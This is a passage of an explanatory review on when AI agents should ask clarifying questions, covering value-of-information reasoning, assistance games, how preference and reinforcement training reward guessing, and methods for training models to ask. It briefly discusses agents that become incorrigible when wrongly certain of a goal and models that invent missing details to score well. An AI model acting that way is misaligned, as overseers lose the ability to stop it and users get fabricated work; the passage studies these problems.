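The worked example also assumed that the head of sales knows which quarter she means. She may not have decided, however, whether the report should recommend closing a product line. Suppose the agent thinks either recommendation is equally likely to be right, and a wrong one would waste 60 minutes of her time. A firm answer would then save her 30 minutes on average. If there is only a 10 percent chance that she has decided, and "I'm not sure" leaves the agent where it started, asking saves her an average of 3 minutes but takes 5 minutes of her time.

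Two short drafts might work better. If reading them takes her 15 minutes but leads to a firm answer two times out of three, they are worth 20 minutes, for a net gain of 5. The formula applies to drafts as well as questions, and Boutilier likewise counts as a query any interaction that gives information about the user's preferences.

However, his model requires those preferences to stay the same throughout. That suits a head of sales who already has a view and recognises it in a draft. If her view depends on which drafts she reads, the agent has no fixed U(θ, a) to estimate. It can still compare her reading time with the likely rework, but it can't use that calculation to choose which drafts to show her.

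## Assistance games: models in which the agent does not know the goal

In the value-of-information calculation, the user only answers questions. In an assistance game, she is a second player. She and the agent both act and get the same reward, but only she knows what earns it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out the best-known version of the assistance game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, an agent observes a person's behaviour and infers which goals would explain it, assuming that she acts as if nobody were learning from her. The cooperative version allows for her acting differently because the agent is watching.

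### The rules of the game

The state, s, is everything both players can see, such as the draft report and the files on the shared drive. Each player has a set of possible actions. The hidden parameter, θ, again stands for what the person wants. She knows its value from the start, while the agent has only a prior, a probability for each possible value.

On each turn, both players look at the state and choose an action. They receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ is the agent's (the superscript R stands for "robot"). Each then sees what the other did, and the agent updates its belief about θ. The players try to maximise their expected total reward, usually with a discount for later turns.

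Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can do as well as possible when the agent bases its actions only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the person uses only these and θ itself. The agent doesn't need to remember how it arrived at its belief.

### When to ask, wait or act

Suppose the head of sales wants the board report to argue either for closing a product line or for keeping it, and the agent doesn't know which. Drafting the right argument saves her 60 minutes, and drafting the wrong one saves her nothing. Answering a question takes 10 minutes of her time because it interrupts other work, but her answer tells the agent which argument she wants.

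The agent can also wait for the next note she adds to the shared drive, which delays the report and counts as 2 lost minutes. The note has an 80 percent chance of being about the line's losses if she wants to close the line, and the same chance of being about its loyal customers if she wants to keep it. After reading the note, the agent can draft or ask.

The table gives the expected minutes saved, using these invented numbers.

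| Agent's belief that she wants to close the line | Draft now | Ask | Wait for her next note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | **50** | 48 |
| 80% | 48 | 50 | **52.4** |
| 95% | **57** | 50 | 55.1 |

When the agent's belief is 80 percent, the chance of a note about losses is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. That note would raise the belief to 94 percent, and drafting would then save an expected 56.5 minutes. A note about customers would lower the belief to 50 percent, and the agent should then ask, which saves 50 minutes. Waiting therefore saves an expected 0.68 × 56.5 + 0.32 × 50 − 2 = 52.4 minutes.

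At 50 percent, one note cannot make the agent sure enough to draft, so it would have to ask anyway and waiting would only delay the question. At 95 percent, even a note about customers would leave it 83 percent sure, so waiting for the note would hardly improve its decision. With these numbers, the agent should ask when its belief is between 33 and 67 percent, wait when it is between 67 and 90 percent, and draft above 90 percent. The same thresholds apply in reverse when it thinks she probably wants to keep the line.

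The agent asks or watches when, given its beliefs, those actions have the highest expected reward, so it needed no explicit rule such as "ask when unsure".

The same reasoning can lead the agent to defer to the user. Suppose, as before, that the agent is 95 percent sure of its report and that emailing the wrong one to the board would waste ten hours of her time. Sending it at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 600 = 27 minutes. If the agent first gives her a minute to stop it, she will block the wrong report, and the expected value rises to 0.95 × 60 − 1 = 56 minutes. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes the more general result that an agent can have a reason to keep its off switch working if it treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence about her goals.

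### Why the person has a reason to teach

The shared reward also changes what the person should do. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches her and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she were working alone, she would make two staples. But if she did so with the robot watching, it would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own work, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

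A head of sales who knows that the agent reads her notes could likewise put a clear heading on her next note. If this made the note 95 percent reliable, waiting would be worth 55 minutes even if the agent had no idea which side she was on, and the agent would no longer need to ask. How much an agent needs to ask therefore depends partly on how much its users adapt to it.

### Learning the goal first and acting on it later

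A more common design separates learning from acting. The system collects evidence about what people want, fits a reward function to it, and then optimises that function. In one version, the agent learns nothing more about the goal once it starts working alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this version as a special case of their game, and prove that the agent's best policy is to maximise the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

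In the sales example, an agent that stopped learning at 80 percent belief would have to draft the case for closing the line, saving an expected 48 minutes. An agent that could keep learning would wait for the note and save an expected 52.4 minutes. Such an agent can also plan its work around an answer it expects to receive later.

Shah and others made the wider case for the combined design in a 2020 paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. One result is that if the person's way of behaving is fixed, the agent's side of the game becomes a POMDP, the kind of problem Boutilier used for choosing questions. Researchers can then apply general POMDP methods, though these become very slow as the number of possible goals grows. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster exact calculation in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement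 Learning*, but researchers still worked with small problems.

Language model developers mostly adopted the two-stage design. Chan, who worked on assistance games at Berkeley, recalls in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that by 2022 the default was to train a reward model on human preferences and then train the language model against it. He thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings.

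### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) showed in *AssistanceZero* that a much larger game was manageable. Their assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft. Only the builder sees the transparent blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose one for each mistake.

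The assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. It cannot send messages, so it has to infer the design from what the builder does. If the builder outlines a foundation, for example, the assistant can dig it out.

The researchers first used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train the assistant with a simulated builder. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. The best of several modified versions built only 7 percent of the house.

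AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the builder will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves, and the network learns from the results. With the same simulated builder, this assistant built 27 percent of the house.

The researchers then compared it with assistants trained by imitation, using a more realistic simulated builder.

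| Assistant's training | Share of the house it built | Builder's actions |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 245 |
| Predicting what builders do | 2.3% | 240 |
| The same, then imitating an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

The two imitation methods correspond to the early stages of training a language model. The expert data came from only nine recorded sessions, so a larger dataset might have produced a better imitator. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to single moves in a shared game.

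After a practice round, sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert human.

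Participants were especially impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. When a builder broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed others that were wrong for the same reason. In one case it had built the walls too high, and it worked out the right height after the builder broke a single block. A correction can therefore give an agent information it would otherwise have to ask for, at least when mistakes are as easy to undo as a misplaced block in Minecraft.

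### Goals that are not on a list

Nobody could list every purpose a board report might have, whereas Minecraft houses have a known format. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by making the hidden part of the game a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change during a conversation. For example, a shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for twelve, and rule out dairy when the agent asks about other requirements. The reward is the number of current goals that the agent satisfies.

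Their method, GOOD, builds on their earlier work on inferring goals from dialogue. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals, and the system removes unlikely ones. In one version, the model repeatedly compares two sets and picks the one that fits the conversation better. The system estimates each set's win rate from these comparisons, and uses a set to choose actions only if the estimate is at least 85 percent and fairly certain. The agent can then act or continue the conversation.

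Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, simulated household chores, writing Python functions and fixing software bugs. Language models played the users and judged the results. In every area, at least one of GOOD's seven configurations scored at least as well as agents that worked from the whole conversation or a summary of it, though GOOD cost slightly more per round. Choosing the best of seven configurations favours GOOD, so this is modest evidence that tracking goals explicitly improves the work.

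A smaller test helps show that the system has more trouble generating the right answer than ranking candidates. On 30 multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave it 20 candidate answers that always included the right one in several wordings. Its pairwise comparisons picked a correct candidate every time, while asking a model directly succeeded 56 to 63 percent of the time. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, its accuracy fell to 33 percent, about the same as the other methods.

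As in CoShop, the simulated users' preferences stayed fixed while the agent's list of goals changed as it learned about them.

### What the agent has to know already

An agent in an assistance game starts with a prior over goals, which someone has to supply. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that the approach replaces the problem of specifying a reward with that of specifying a prior over rewards. If the head of sales wants to sell the product line to a competitor, but the agent considers only closing it or keeping it, the agent will interpret everything she writes as support for one of those two options and never reach the right answer. A language model can supply a broader prior than a hand-written list, but GOOD's results suggest that this prior can still miss the right goal.

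A bad prior can also remove the agent's reason to defer to the human. An agent that is wrongly certain of the human's goal expects to gain nothing by letting the human stop it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines such problems by dropping the assumption that the agent has the right form of the reward function.

The agent also needs an accurate model of how people behave. Suppose the head of sales adds notes in no particular order, but the agent treats them as 80 percent reliable. At 80 percent belief, waiting is then worth 47 minutes, which is worse than asking or drafting at once. The agent would wait anyway, because it calculates that waiting is worth 52.4 minutes.

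Laidlaw and colleagues found that simulated Minecraft builders that acted almost perfectly predicted real people poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best simulated builders combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions from five people. Office workers' habits vary much more than Minecraft builders' habits, so modeling them well would probably require far more data.

### A goal that stays fixed

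In the standard game, the person knows θ from the start and θ never changes, so the game is a better model of a goal the person has not stated than of one they have not yet formed.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) relaxed part of this assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. Their human player repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards she can learn only by trying them, as someone might discover whether she likes durian. The robot helps her while she learns, so it must estimate what she currently believes as well as what she would enjoy. However, how much she will like each option is still fixed before she tries it.

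*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that treating every change of mind as learning in this way avoids the question of how to help someone whose values really change. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. She may not have one yet if she constructs her preferences while choosing. Ma and colleagues' version allows goals to change, but a designer would still have to specify how the agent's drafts change them.

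Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) propose helping a person without inferring her goal, by increasing her ability to control her environment. For the board report, this could again mean delivering the figures and charts without a recommendation. She could then use them for either argument, but she would still have to choose one and probably do some of the writing.

### Interaction as a trained skill

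Assistance games support premise 4, that the agent has to get missing information from the person during the work, because the agent can do its best work only if it keeps learning from her. They also weaken one reading of premise 5, that training cannot teach an agent how to get that information.

A search procedure guided AssistanceZero's training, but the trained assistant still built 27 percent of the house with search turned off, so its skill at helping was in the weights. It got its information about each particular house from the builder's actions, and a version trained without memory of earlier moves contributed almost nothing.

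The assistant never learned to ask questions because the game had no action for asking one. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in similar games, with chat messages as the actions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines such a game, in which reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help all make the outcome worse for the user.

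## Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Unlike AssistanceZero, a language model can always write a question, but ordinary training seldom rewards it for asking. Developers mostly reward replies that raters prefer and finished tasks that a program can check. Guessing tends to score better than asking by both measures.

### Comparing one reply at a time

In preference training, a rater reads a conversation and chooses between possible replies. The developer then trains the model to write more replies like the chosen ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect this procedure explains why models so often assume one meaning of an ambiguous request. A rater can judge a direct answer immediately, but has to imagine the rest of the conversation to judge a clarifying question.

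Suppose three heads of sales each ask for "the quarterly sales report". One means the financial quarter, one the calendar quarter, and one the latest three months. The model can write a report on the financial quarter, or it can ask "Which months should it cover?" and write the report after the user answers. The table shows how many of the three users have the report they wanted.

| Model's first reply | After the first reply | After any answer from the user and the model's second reply |
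|---|---|---|
| Report on the financial quarter | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| "Which months should it cover?" | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A label based only on the first reply ranks the report above the question, even though asking would have satisfied everyone. Real raters may favour the report even more strongly, because a rater with no particular quarter in mind compares a finished document with a single line of text.

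Developers also commonly merge several raters' choices into one label by majority vote. If two of three raters take "quarter" to mean the financial quarter, the model learns that reading, and the label omits the disagreement that should have prompted a question.

### What preference training did to questions

An early study tested this explanation on models that are now old. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations each from collections of emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. GPT-3.5 wrote its own version of each message from the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, based on the conversation up to that point. The researchers then counted "grounding acts", such as clarifying questions, follow-up questions and short acknowledgements like "I see", which people use to check that they understand each other.

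GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than human messages to contain a grounding act, such as a request for clarification. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8 percent of their messages, compared with 0.6 percent for GPT-3.5. In emotional support conversations, people asked for clarification in 3.1 percent of messages and GPT-3.5 never did.

To find the cause, the researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at ten points during each of two stages. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate example replies, which had no measurable effect on whether it used grounding acts at the same points as people. In the second stage, preference training, the match with people got steadily worse. Questions appeared in 13.8 percent of the preferred replies and 18.4 percent of the rejected ones, so the preference data also discouraged asking them.

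However, Mistral did not clearly ask less after preference training. It wrote clarifying questions in 0.9 percent of messages, compared with 0.5 percent before, a difference well within the margin of error. Its timing did get worse. The preference data was also synthetic, so this part of the study is weak evidence about human raters. A second group of models, trained on human preferences, provides better evidence. Their use of grounding acts fell by 7 to 12 percent on average, depending on the training method, and their agreement with people on when to use them fell by about 40 percent.

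Instructions alone did not fix the timing either. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask more, its follow-up questions in the emotional-support conversations rose from 11 to 42 percent of messages, well above the human rate of 28 percent. But the timing of its questions matched that of people's questions only slightly better than before.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in logs of real use. Models started a clarification about a third as often as people did, and early failures to establish a shared understanding predicted later breakdowns in the conversation.

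A model might fail to ask because it doesn't notice the ambiguity, in which case the reward would be only part of the problem. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested this with 1,000 factual questions on ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When just given the question, they typically answered more than 95 percent of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5 percent of ambiguous questions.

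Su and Cardie blame rewards that favour useful-looking answers, but they did not test this by varying the training. Their models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so the 60 to 80 percent figure overstates how well they told clear questions from ambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer. An agent with a full shared drive might likewise take the files as a sign that it can go ahead, even if none of them settles what the head of sales meant.

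### Training tasks with nobody to ask

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks discourages questions for a different reason. An agent learning to repair software typically receives a complete description of the fault, a copy of the code and tests that determine its reward. If it asks a question, nobody replies, and it has used up one of a limited number of steps.

Let p be the agent's chance of success if it starts work at once, p′ its chance if it asks first, and c the reward it loses by spending steps on the question. Asking pays only if

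p′ − p > c

With no user to answer, a question brings no information, so p′ equals p and asking can never raise the reward. An agent that learns never to ask has learned the best policy for that environment. That policy is a bad one once the agent moves to an office where the head of sales could answer its question in a minute.

Some training tasks accidentally leave out necessary information, and right-or-wrong grading favours guessing on them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this argument for factual questions. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores 0. A clarifying question also scores 0 if the grader treats it as the final answer.

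*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) warns that reinforcement learning can encourage models to invent missing information. Models trained to reason at length don't reliably avoid this problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that such models wrote more reasoning about problems with too little information to solve than about solvable ones. People in a small comparison study put about the same effort into both.

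Training without a user may also affect how agents ask questions. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that some agents spread their questions over many turns when they could have combined them, and suggests that their training included no simulated user to discourage the extra turns. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark did not compare training methods.

### Benchmarks that repeat the design

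Developers use benchmarks to decide which training methods work, so a benchmark that gives no credit for asking can steer them away from methods that teach models to ask. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found that only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

Coding benchmarks usually give complete instructions at the start. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that the most common kind of user kept a stable goal but corrected the agent's work in detail. Others made vague requests and left decisions to the agent. In roughly 5 to 8 percent of sessions, the user changed the goal partway through.

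A benchmark can also penalise an agent for checking in when the user wants it to. In one task from *PersonaCUABench*, a simulated retired user wants the agent to confirm a fixed price before it sends a job offer. One agent stopped before sending. The user rated the result 5 out of 5, but the automatic check marked the task as failed because no offer had been sent. Of the 343 runs on action tasks that scored lower than they did with the original, complete request, 138 involved stops that the user had asked for. If a developer used the same check as a training reward, the agent would learn to send the offer.

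The researchers also reran GPT-6 Astra with a rule that it had to ask at least one question before acting. On action tasks with the original request, its completion rate fell from 58 to 47 percent, because the simulated user's replies added constraints that were not in the original instruction. The check still measured success against that instruction, so some of the drop may reflect the agent following the added constraints.

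### Requests that arrive in pieces

Asking helps only if the model can use information that arrives later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. They split each instruction across several messages from a simulated user. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes to melting.

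Scores fell by 39 percent on average when the pieces arrived one message at a time. When the same pieces arrived together as a list, models kept 95 percent of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Most of the drop came from models becoming less reliable. Their best runs got only 16 percent worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled.

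Models often answered before they had enough information and then built on their own wrong assumptions. On the coding and arithmetic tasks, they averaged 30.9 when they first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so part of this difference could come from which problems they waited on. The simulated user also revealed a new piece of information at each turn whether or not the model asked, so the experiment tests waiting and using late information more directly than it tests asking.

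Laban and Hayashi also tested fixes that a harness could apply outside the model. Repeating all the earlier pieces of the instructions with each new message raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 65, far below its 93 with complete instructions. Restating everything once at the end raised it to 77, but a harness can't predict which message from a real user will be the last. They conclude that models themselves need to handle such conversations.

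*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the diagnosis. Many real users would correct a model's wrong assumptions, but the simulated users never do, and the paper attributes the failures to models misreading what users mean rather than to a lack of ability. Rewriting the users' messages before the model read them recovered much of the lost performance, so a more capable harness can do better than simple repetition. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse than their simulations, because real users may be unclear, give up or never supply everything the model needs.

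Newer models have improved only modestly on this test. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team reran it on models from GPT-5 onward and found a 33 percent drop in accuracy. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 percent. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar drop on questions that require several linked facts, and the drop persisted when the models could look up documents.

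### What developers say they want

Developers' written guidance differs from what these rewards encourage. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the document's provisions. It is a guideline, the level that context can most easily override. OpenAI's October 2025 version lists misunderstanding a task and being misled by instructions hidden in a website as ways an assistant can end up with misaligned goals. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That could matter if the head of sales types "second quarter" when the board is meeting about the third.

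Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good judgement over strict rules, and aims for a model that understands its situation well enough to work out sensible rules for itself. Under this approach, the model would decide whether to ask a clarifying question or check in by weighing the interruption against the risk of a mistake each time, much as in the value-of-information calculation. A fixed rule such as "always confirm the reporting period" would be easier to test but would annoy a user whose last eight reports all covered the same kind of quarter.

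Guidance affects a model's habits only if the developer builds it into training or the model's instructions. If training still rewards guessing, the model may keep guessing despite the guidance.

### Changing the reward and the environment

Someone who expects training to solve the problem can accept all of this evidence. On their view, the models guess because guessing earns more reward, so developers should change the reward. Developers could add a simulated user to the environment, score the result after the conversation instead of after the first reply, and apply a small penalty for each question. In the formula above, p′ would then exceed p whenever the user's answer helped, and the same training would encourage useful questions.

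Several groups have made such changes with some success. Zhang and colleagues labelled replies by whether the user eventually got the right answer, and preferred the direct answer in a tie so that models wouldn't learn to ask needlessly. *When and What to Ask* (2026) subtracts 2 points for answering too early and gives up to 1 point for a question that covers all the missing details. Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the reward for several small reasoning models and raised their ability to recognise unanswerable problems by 14.7 percent on average. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models on the answers they gave when requests were complete, and concluded that the failure on requests that arrive in pieces is "largely closeable".

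These results are strong evidence against the claim that models cannot learn when to ask. They don't affect the other reading of premise 5, since a model trained to ask still needs the head of sales to tell it which quarter she means. To use the repaired rewards, the developer also needs a known right answer to score the conversation against. A simulated user can supply one for the choice of quarter, but if the head of sales hasn't decided whether to close the product line, the developer has no right answer to put in the simulation.

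## Training models to ask clarifying questions

Developers can make a model ask questions by instructing it to, without training it. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach, which they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). They instructed GPT-4 to interview people about which news articles they like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what makes an email address valid. Depending on the condition, the model asked open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for the person to judge. In a comparison condition, people wrote down their views without any help.

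Each of the 388 participants had up to five minutes to answer questions or write a description of their views. They then judged new cases, such as 16 articles or 28 situations involving stolen bread, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from these responses. Open-ended questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions for news articles and email addresses, and about equally good ones for the bread situations. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and said that the questions raised points they hadn't thought of.

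An interview that raises new points could also change people's minds. The researchers found no sign of this, since people in the interview groups judged the cases much as people in the writing group did. However, comparing group averages would miss changes in opposite directions.

In these interviews, GPT-4 only had to ask questions. An agent also has to decide whether to ask, and instructions alone work badly for this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about financial tables and text. When its instructions let it choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on about 33 percent of the ambiguous questions and 41 percent of the clear ones. When the instructions made it ask first every time, its answers were less accurate than when it never asked.

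### Early training methods

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a model to ask better questions by having it learn from its own best conversations. They paired everyday requests, such as which wine goes with steak, with descriptions of invented people. GPT-4 saw both and wrote an ideal answer for that person. The model in training, Mistral 7B, saw only the request. It held ten short conversations with another model that played the person, and could ask up to three questions in each.

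The researchers kept the conversation *s* with the highest value of

log p(g | t, s)

where *t* is the request, *g* is GPT-4's ideal answer, and *p* is the probability that the original Mistral model gives to this answer after reading the request and the conversation. If the person has mentioned that she dislikes red wine, for example, an ideal answer that recommends a white becomes easier to predict. The researchers trained the model on the winning conversations and repeated the process. After two rounds, its answers won 72 percent of comparisons with the original model's.

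As a check, they swapped in replies based on a different person's description. The probability of the ideal answer still rose over the rounds of training but stayed much lower, so most of the benefit came from learning about the right person.

In one variation of the method, the researchers trained the model only on questions, and it became worse at answering. In another, they also trained it on GPT-4's ideal answers, and it started making things up, probably because those answers relied on personal details that had never come up in the conversation. Training it on answers it had written itself after its best conversations avoided both problems.

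Zhang and colleagues labelled replies by whether the user eventually got the right answer. They simulated a separate user for each accepted answer to a factual question, then scored each clarifying question by the share of these users who got their own answer after replying to it. Three small models trained on these labels scored 4 to 5 percent higher than the same models trained on ordinary labels, which are based only on the first reply. When a model could also choose to answer directly, its decisions about whether to ask became 3 percent more accurate.

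*CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how a longer conversation would continue, whereas Zhang and colleagues simulated only one question and reply. It combines rewards for task performance, efficiency and engagement. It also includes a test in which people wrote documents with an assistant and rated it from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges. These ratings measure how the conversation felt to the user, which a check of the finished document would miss.

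### The hide-and-recover recipe

Later methods mostly share a recipe that turns the usual test of incomplete requests into training. For the sales report, it works as follows.

1. The developer starts with a complete request, such as a report on January to March, for the directors and the bank, that leaves out individual salespeople's figures and argues for closing a product line.
2. A language model hides some of these details and rewrites the rest as an ordinary request, such as "Prepare the quarterly sales report for the board."
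3. The model in training asks questions, and a simulated user who has the complete request answers them.
4. The model produces the result, or a full description of what it now thinks the user wants.
5. Software compares this with the complete request and calculates a reward.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to this reward.

Because the developer has the complete request, the software can check exactly what the model found out. The model can also practise on many thousands of conversations without taking up anyone's time, although simulated users may not behave like real ones.

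If the simulated user recites the whole request whenever the model asks "Could you tell me more?", the model will learn to ask that every time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore trained with a simulated user that reveals information only in response to specific, relevant questions (*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*).

Many versions of the recipe have the model attempt the same request several times and compare the attempts. Suppose a request leaves out four details, and four attempts recover one, two, two and three of them. If the reward is the fraction recovered, the average is 0.5, so training makes the questions in the best attempt more likely and those in the worst less likely. If the model can guess one of the details without asking, all four attempts will tend to include it. Their rewards then rise together, so training doesn't reinforce the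 guess.

### Recovering hidden details of a picture

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) tests this recipe with a model that has to find out what picture a user wants and then write a description for an image generator. The researchers started with detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into 20 to 45 details, and hid 1 to 15 of them. One request mentions a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole but leaves out the black horse and buggy on the sign, the blue sky behind it and six other details.

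A second model checked the final description for each hidden detail with a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the caution sign weathered?" The reward was the share that the description contained:

reward = hidden details recovered / details hidden

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model, in about 150,000 practice conversations altogether. In each conversation, the model could ask up to one question per hidden detail. One version practised with a patient user who answered every question, and the other with an impatient user who could stop answering at any point.

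The table shows the average share of hidden details recovered on 78 new requests.

| Test condition | Untrained model | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per hidden detail, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| One question per hidden detail, impatient user | about 28% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Model decides when to stop, impatient user | about 13% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

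Training raised recovery from 27.7 to 78.2 percent with a patient user and the same number of questions. When the model couldn't ask questions, the version trained with patient users did no better than the untrained model, and the version trained with impatient users gained only 3.4 points. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the conversation, rather than from better guesses about what pictures usually contain.

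Part of the gain probably came from the trained models asking for more at once. Their questions were 22 to 37 words longer on average. In an audit of the version trained with patient users, 31 percent of the replies revealed two or more hidden details, although the researchers had intended each question to cover only one. Only 1 percent of the details in the replies were unrelated to what the model had asked, so it had not found a way to make the simulated user recite the description.

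### The same model with real people

The researchers then compared the untrained model with the version trained with patient users, in a study with 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph and wrote a request for an image like it. The model asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any time. The image generator produced one picture from the model's description.

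The researchers measured progress by converting texts and images into lists of numbers and calculating how similar they were. Asking questions raised the text's similarity to the photograph's original description by 0.035 with the trained model and 0.018 with the untrained one. It raised the generated image's similarity to the photograph by 0.016 and 0.0085, respectively. With the trained model, participants answered an average of 2.81 questions per round and rounds took 440 seconds, compared with 4.90 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained model.

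The trained model's advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions. When they answered one question or none, the researchers found no significant difference, which fits the simulated results. The improvements in similarity were small, perhaps because half of the participants' initial requests were already at least 74 words long. The researchers note that higher similarity doesn't show that people were more satisfied.

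The trained model asked fewer questions, but questions and answers together averaged 267 words per round, compared with 195 for the untrained model. This would probably suit a head of sales who loses focus when interrupted, but it might annoy one answering on her phone between meetings.

Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so their goal was fixed. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that people often delegate work while their preferences are still uncertain or changing, and that the method needs further testing in those cases.

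### Deciding when to stop

The trained models did worse when they had to decide for themselves when to stop asking. In tests with patient users, the version trained with patient users asked an average of 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden details, and the version trained with impatient users asked 4.8 fewer. Across the tests, recovery was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than with one question per hidden detail.

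The likely reason is that the models never practised this decision. In training, they kept asking until they reached the limit or the user stopped answering, so no reward depended on their choice to stop. Even so, they did far better than the untrained model, which rarely asked when it had a choice and recovered no more than when it couldn't ask.

The researchers found no clear evidence that training with impatient users teaches a model to ask its most valuable questions first, as they had thought it might. When tested with impatient users, the model trained with impatient users recovered 3 to 4 points less than the one trained with patient users.

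The study with real people suggests a possible flaw in the simulation. Participants stopped sooner when the questions were better, perhaps because they felt they had already explained what mattered. The simulated user stopped at random, regardless of how much it had said. The researchers propose simulated users who keep answering until they have said everything important, which would make when they stop depend on the model's questions.

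### Rewarding the questions themselves

Software can quickly check whether a description mentions a horse and buggy, but finding out whether a question helped a coding agent takes much longer, because the agent may need dozens of steps to finish the job. Some developers therefore reward the questions instead of the finished work.

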